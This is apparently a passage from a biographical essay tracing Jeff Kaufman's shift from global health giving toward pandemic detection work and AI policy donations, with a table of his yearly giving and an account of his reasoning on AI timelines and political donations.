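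Kaufman hopes that attackers will eventually give up on stealth pandemics because they know they would be caught. If they do, nobody will be able to tell, since a deterred attack looks the same as one that nobody planned. In a forum comment, he lists what he would need to estimate to judge the impact of his job, including how likely someone is to engineer a pathogen, how much earlier his team would flag it and how much harm the earlier warning would prevent. In 2023 he wrote that in one sense his impact so far had been zero, because the system couldn't yet flag anything, though he thought its expected value was high.

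Kaufman had lowered his standard without quite saying so. In 2015 he wanted feedback that showed whether people were "actually helping", but in 2022 he asked only that it be practical to tell "whether you're making good progress and executing well". The second standard is more reasonable. Nobody can observe an averted catastrophe, so the first would rule out almost any work to prevent one. He had already accepted the weaker standard for asteroids in 2015, when he treated cataloguing them as progress even though it had not yet prevented an impact.

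### AI in the pandemic plan

Kaufman began thinking about AI again through this job. In November 2024 he wrote a strategy note for colleagues, which he later published as *AI Advances and Detection Strategy* (2025). Until then he had thought AI mattered to the NAO mainly because it could speed up potential attackers, so the team had to build a full detection system sooner. He now thought AI should also change what the team did first.

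He imagined every senior researcher having AI help equal to as many smart junior staff as they could manage. Analysis would then become fast and cheap, but AI couldn't go back and collect last year's wastewater, and partnerships with the people who supply samples would still take time to build. So he wanted to collect more data, start sooner and sign up more partners, even before the team could make full use of the results. He thought AI was likely enough to advance this fast that the team should plan for it, but he didn't claim it was certain. By April 2025 the team had begun to greatly expand its pilot system.

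AI is providing some of the help he expected. As the data grew, the software flagged so many sequences that they threatened to overwhelm the human reviewers. SecureBio now has leading AI models check the sequences first and handle the clear-cut cases, which has cut the reviewers' workload by about 80%.

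## Did his donations follow his views?

Kaufman's donations followed his views, but a year or two later. He retracted his old argument about existential risk in June 2022, yet nearly half of what he and Wise gave in 2023 still went to GiveWell. The large shift away from global health came in 2024.

Kaufman lists every gift with its date and recipient, and adding up those entries gives the shares in the last column.

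| Year | Income | Given | Share to global health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $256,000 | $128,556 | 53% |
| 2015 | $314,000 | $168,304 | 50% |
| 2016 | $327,000 | $160,635 | 50% |
| 2017 | $289,000 | $142,000 | 50% |
| 2018 | $407,000 | $209,585 | 51% |
| 2019 | $442,000 | $235,026 | 51% |
| 2020 | $567,000 | $264,727 | 50% |
| 2021 | $782,000 | $400,000 | 50% |
| 2022 | $369,000 | $183,000 | 34% |
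| 2023 | $153,800 | $74,000 | 47% |
| 2024 | $154,400 | $80,100 | 20% |
| 2025 | $176,400 | $142,484 | 7% |

Until 2021 nearly everything else went to movement building, at first through the Centre for Effective Altruism and later through funds that support the movement's organisations and projects. This is the 50-50 split he described in his 2015 talk, and that year he gave $84,152 to each cause. He had already been dividing his donations this way for three years, with 49% going to global health in 2012 and 48% in 2013. From 2008 to 2010 he gave everything to Oxfam America. The profile *Jeff Kaufman* says the couple gave away half their income from 2009, but his own figures are 32% for 2009, 37% for 2010 and nothing for 2011.

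Money for movement building also supports particular causes. Half of Kaufman's 2021 donations went to the EA Infrastructure Fund, whose *September-December 2021* report includes $270,500 for a Norwegian giving platform and $4,000 for a study of mental health problems among effective altruists. In 2012 he gave $21,053 to 80,000 Hours, which put AI at the top of its list in 2016. So he was probably helping AI safety a little in the years when he argued against prioritising it.

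### What the totals leave out

Kaufman counts only what he and Wise gave to charities themselves. He lists matching gifts from his employer, donations to politicians and salary he turned down, but keeps them out of the totals. He also counts some payments made in early January toward the year before. The 2025 total works like this:

$42,172 + $50,156 + $50,156 = $142,484

The couple gave the first amount in December 2025, in equal parts to GiveWell and three AI groups, so GiveWell got about $10,543, or 7% of the 2025 total. The other two payments, to the Secure AI Project and the American Security Fund, were made on 6 January 2026 because some of the money was in stock and took longer to transfer. The 2025 total doesn't include another $50,059 that they gave to the AI Policy Network in February 2026.

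The couple's 2025 donations were 81% of their adjusted gross income, a figure from their tax return that excludes the $51,564 they put into retirement accounts before tax. Counting that money as income would lower the share to 63%. The 81% also leaves out $61,000 of salary that Kaufman turned down at SecureBio and $29,200 that the couple gave to political candidates, both of which would raise the share. Including all three amounts brings it back to about 81%.

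In 2022 Kaufman leaned against turning down salary because he wanted to keep his giving simple to explain. He later tried it anyway, starting with a 10% cut and increasing it to 75%. He stopped in early 2026 because he wanted more say over where the money went.

Leaving Google affected his donations far more than any of this. The couple gave $400,000 in 2021 and $74,000 in 2023. Their global health giving fell from $200,000 in 2021 to $10,543 in 2025. If they had kept to the 50-50 split, they would have given global health about $71,000 in 2025. Roughly two-thirds of the fall therefore came from having less to give, and one-third from choosing other causes.

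The timing also means most of Kaufman's lifetime giving reflects his earlier views. From 2008 to 2025 the couple gave about $2.4 million. Roughly 47% of it went to global health and poverty, and only about a tenth to the technology policy and AI groups they have supported since 2023.

### From bednets to AI policy

In *Our 2022 Giving* (2022), Kaufman wrote that he and his wife would still give half their income that year, even though his new job paid so much less that they would keep less than before even if they stopped donating. They had considered giving half of what they earned before he changed jobs and a smaller share of what they earned afterward. They decided to give half of the full year's income because FTX's recent collapse had made donations to the movement's projects more valuable, and because they didn't know what norm to encourage for people who take lower-paid jobs for altruistic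 reasons.

Kaufman planned to divide the money between GiveWell and the EA Infrastructure Fund "as in past years", but the fund got $121,000 and GiveWell $62,000. He gave no reason in that post for the uneven split. The most likely reason is the FTX collapse, which hit the movement's own projects hardest, so GiveWell's 34% share for 2022 doesn't show that he was shifting toward AI.

The 2023 figure is also slightly misleading. The couple gave $37,000 to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, $35,000 to GiveWell and $2,000 to 1Day Sooner, which campaigns to speed up vaccines, including one for malaria. If 1Day Sooner counts as global health, they again split their donations equally, with global health still receiving half and Horizon receiving the half that had gone to movement building. In 2024 they gave Horizon $64,000 and GiveWell $16,000.

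Horizon helps people with technical expertise move into policy and government jobs, especially on AI and biotechnology. *Suggestions for Individual Donors From Open Philanthropy Staff* (Berger, 2023) includes both Horizon and 1Day Sooner. Julian Hazell recommended Horizon there, citing its record of attracting talented fellows and the demand for experts in government. He also wanted Horizon to raise more than half its money from donors other than Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy (2024) suggested Horizon again on 2 December 2024, six days before Kaufman's larger gift.

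Kaufman included a link to a recommendation with each of his Horizon gifts, so he was probably relying on someone else's research, as he had with GiveWell. But Open Philanthropy's staff recommended these gifts only as good options within each field, so Kaufman himself decided to put AI policy ahead of malaria.

Horizon is also an indirect way to reduce AI risk. It doesn't present itself as an existential-risk organisation, and its fellows work on many other policy questions. One contributor to *samin's shortform*, a forum thread, thinks donors worried about existential risk should ask how much expertise in technology policy leads to the outcomes they want, and that someone could reasonably conclude the connection is weak or even negative. Kaufman's 2025 gifts were more direct. Groups with AI in their names, including a centre for AI journalism, received 57% of the total, and the American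 Security Fund received another 35%.

### Why give 81% in one year?

Kaufman gives two main reasons for donating from his savings, which are that the
savings may soon be worth less to him and that charities may get more out of money now than later.

The first appears in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, where he imagines three futures. If AI goes very badly, his savings will be mostly useless and he will wish he had done more to prevent it. If AI goes very well, the world will be so rich that he won't need his savings. The money would make his life better only if AI turns out to be "not that big a deal", which he thinks is becoming unlikely.

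His odds for 2028 complicate this. He gives a 55% chance that the world will have changed substantially by then, mainly because of AI. That is up sharply from 2024, when he put about 10% on AI, war or other major events making everything weird by 2026. He divides the 55% like this:

- 10% for futures that go very badly, in which neither he nor his readers are around for a follow-up post
- 10% for futures so good that he no longer needs to work on biosecurity
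- 35% for strange futures in which people survive but things aren't clearly good

Kaufman asks readers not to put much weight on the numbers. Still, they leave a 45% chance that 2028 looks fairly normal, and the 35% doesn't fit any of his three futures. Savings might matter a lot in a world that is strange but not ruined. He considers a bad future short of extinction the largest risk in his plan, but has trouble seeing how somewhat higher savings would help much.

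That answer is reasonable for him, because he has a lot of money left. The couple's net worth rose 18% after inflation in the year they gave away 81% of their income, because of stock returns on their retirement savings. He concluded that they should stop contributing to retirement accounts too. When he posted *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* on the EA Forum, one reader agreed, reasoning that people whose wealth grows while they give that much must be close to being able to retire. Another had far smaller savings, felt "slight anxiety", and wondered whether to build a solid retirement plan before donating more. For someone in that position, a 45% chance of a normal world is a strong reason to keep saving.

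Another reader asked Kaufman whether they could find a bet about when transformative AI will arrive that would benefit them both. Someone who expects a catastrophe can't enjoy winnings after one, so the usual solution is for the sceptic to pay now and the worried person to pay back more later if the world is still normal. Kaufman's giving already works rather like that, because he is spending money now that he would mainly miss in a normal world.

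His argument about timing came earlier, in December 2025. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Kaufman (2025) pointed out that many employees of Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, have views close to effective altruism and might soon be rich, because a stock market listing was under discussion at a valuation of about $300 billion. If even a small part of that wealth reached the causes he cares about, they could go from lacking money to lacking the capacity to use it.

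He imagined a charity that will get $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year, and a donor with $200,000. If the donor splits the money evenly, the charity has $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. If the donor gives everything now, it has $1.2 million and then $10 million. The second $100,000 increases the budget by 9% if given this year but only 1% if given next year. Giving early also gives the charity time to hire and prepare, and Kaufman knew from the NAO how long it takes to expand a programme. He wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy started funding it.

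Readers raised many doubts when Kaufman posted this on the forum. One saw a 50% chance that Anthropic would never go public and thought the movement had relied too much on FTX's money. Others replied that staff could sell shares without a listing, as OpenAI's staff had, and that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic and whom Kaufman interviewed in 2017, made that pledge widely known in January 2026. But one reader expected many of the newly rich to find reasons to keep money they had meant to give.

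A subtler objection was that the largest funders should already have anticipated this. If they expect much more money next year, they can spend more this year, until a dollar does about as much good in either year. But funding has not been that smooth. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments are on course to roughly triple in 2026. If the charity in Kaufman's example got $3 million in the second year instead of $10 million, the extra $100,000 would still increase its budget by 9% in the first year and only about 3% in the second. So his advice holds even if Anthropic's staff give much less than he hoped, as long as the charity could use the money well in both years.

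The argument for giving sooner applies only to work that the new donors will want to fund. One reader doubted that Anthropic money would help a group campaigning to pause AI development. A comment under *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (2025) raised the wider worry that donors whose wealth depends on AI companies could bias what the movement believes and says. If a group can't expect money from these donors later, their arrival is no reason to rush a donation to it, because it will need the money just as much next year.

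### Giving to candidates

Political campaigns are almost certain to miss out on the new money, because much of what Anthropic's employees are likely to give is in donor-advised funds, which can pay charities but not campaigns. American law also limits how much anyone can give a candidate directly, so a billionaire can give no more than an engineer can. In June 2026, Kaufman concluded from this that he should make political donations his main way of giving (Kaufman 2026, *Coming Around To Political Donations*).

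Kaufman and Wise had donated to a political candidate once before, giving $5,800 in February 2022 to Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate who had worked on pandemic preparedness. Flynn lost the primary and returned $3,219.52. Kaufman thought Flynn had had enough money, and decided to look next time for evidence that voters liked the candidate. In October 2025 the couple gave $14,000 to each of the congressional campaigns of Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, both state legislators. That is the most a couple can give one candidate for a primary and a general election combined. They would have to give that much to about ten candidates a year to match what they gave to charity in 2025.

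Kaufman isn't naturally opposed to the AI industry. In *Conflicted on AI Politics* (2025), he describes himself as temperamentally on the side of building things. He has three main worries about AI:

- it could let ordinary people create pandemics
- it could make totalitarian surveillance much easier
- people could gradually put it in charge of critical systems without good safeguards

He rejects several popular complaints about AI, including those about energy, water and art. He thinks people often massively overstate the energy and water use, and he expects people to spend more hours creating art as it gets easier. He does take scams, cheating at school and unemployment seriously. He points out that railways increased the demand for horses at first, and better transport made horses economically marginal only later. He expects AI to do the same to human workers, possibly quickly.

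This makes it awkward for him to choose allies. People who object to AI's water use may want to slow AI down as much as he does, and political movements usually have to include people who disagree about a lot. But he thinks the same habit of stressing the negatives has done real harm by blocking housing and nuclear power. When he wrote the post, he had decided to keep objecting to arguments he thinks are wrong while trying to be less adversarial. Donating to particular candidates partly avoids this problem because he can choose them by what he expects them to do in office. Most so far have been Democrats, though he says party isn't his goal. Thing of Things' *Donation recommendations for effective altruists (July 2026)* (2026) also urges Americans to give directly to candidates, but opens its case with Donald Trump's threat to democracy.

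Bores lost his New York primary in June 2026, by 39% to 35%. A forum reader, Manuel Allgaier, reported that a group opposed to AI regulation had spent $8 million against Bores and other groups had spent $19 million supporting him, together about $270 per vote cast. At that rate, the couple's $14,000 paid for about 50 votes, and Bores lost by around 4,000. The donation's value lay in a small chance of changing the result, so one loss doesn't prove it was a mistake, though it does show how small that chance can be when outside groups spend this heavily.

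Ian Turner, another reader, made the more basic objection that politics is hard to understand and that even afterwards a donor often can't tell whether a gift made a difference. Kaufman replied that he follows recommendations from a working group run by Eric Neyman, and that evaluating charities and judging the impact of his own job are hard too. Turner answered that his problem was choosing whom to trust. He had checked GiveWell's reasoning himself, he said, but an evaluator of campaigns has to keep much of the most important information private.

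Kaufman began his post by recalling the argument that first interested him, a 2021 forum essay on why small donors can matter in elections. Rachel Shu, who wrote it, explained in a reply that she had published it as part of a coordinated political strategy, to prepare readers for the later appeal for Flynn. That hidden purpose supports Turner's point about trust, though it doesn't make the essay wrong.

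Kaufman is glad to have found something that an independent donor can do unusually well, but he finds the change "kind of depressing" because it takes him further from people who would clearly benefit from his money today. He felt the same way when he moved away from global poverty. If he keeps making political donations, his published totals will reflect his giving less accurately, because they leave those donations out.
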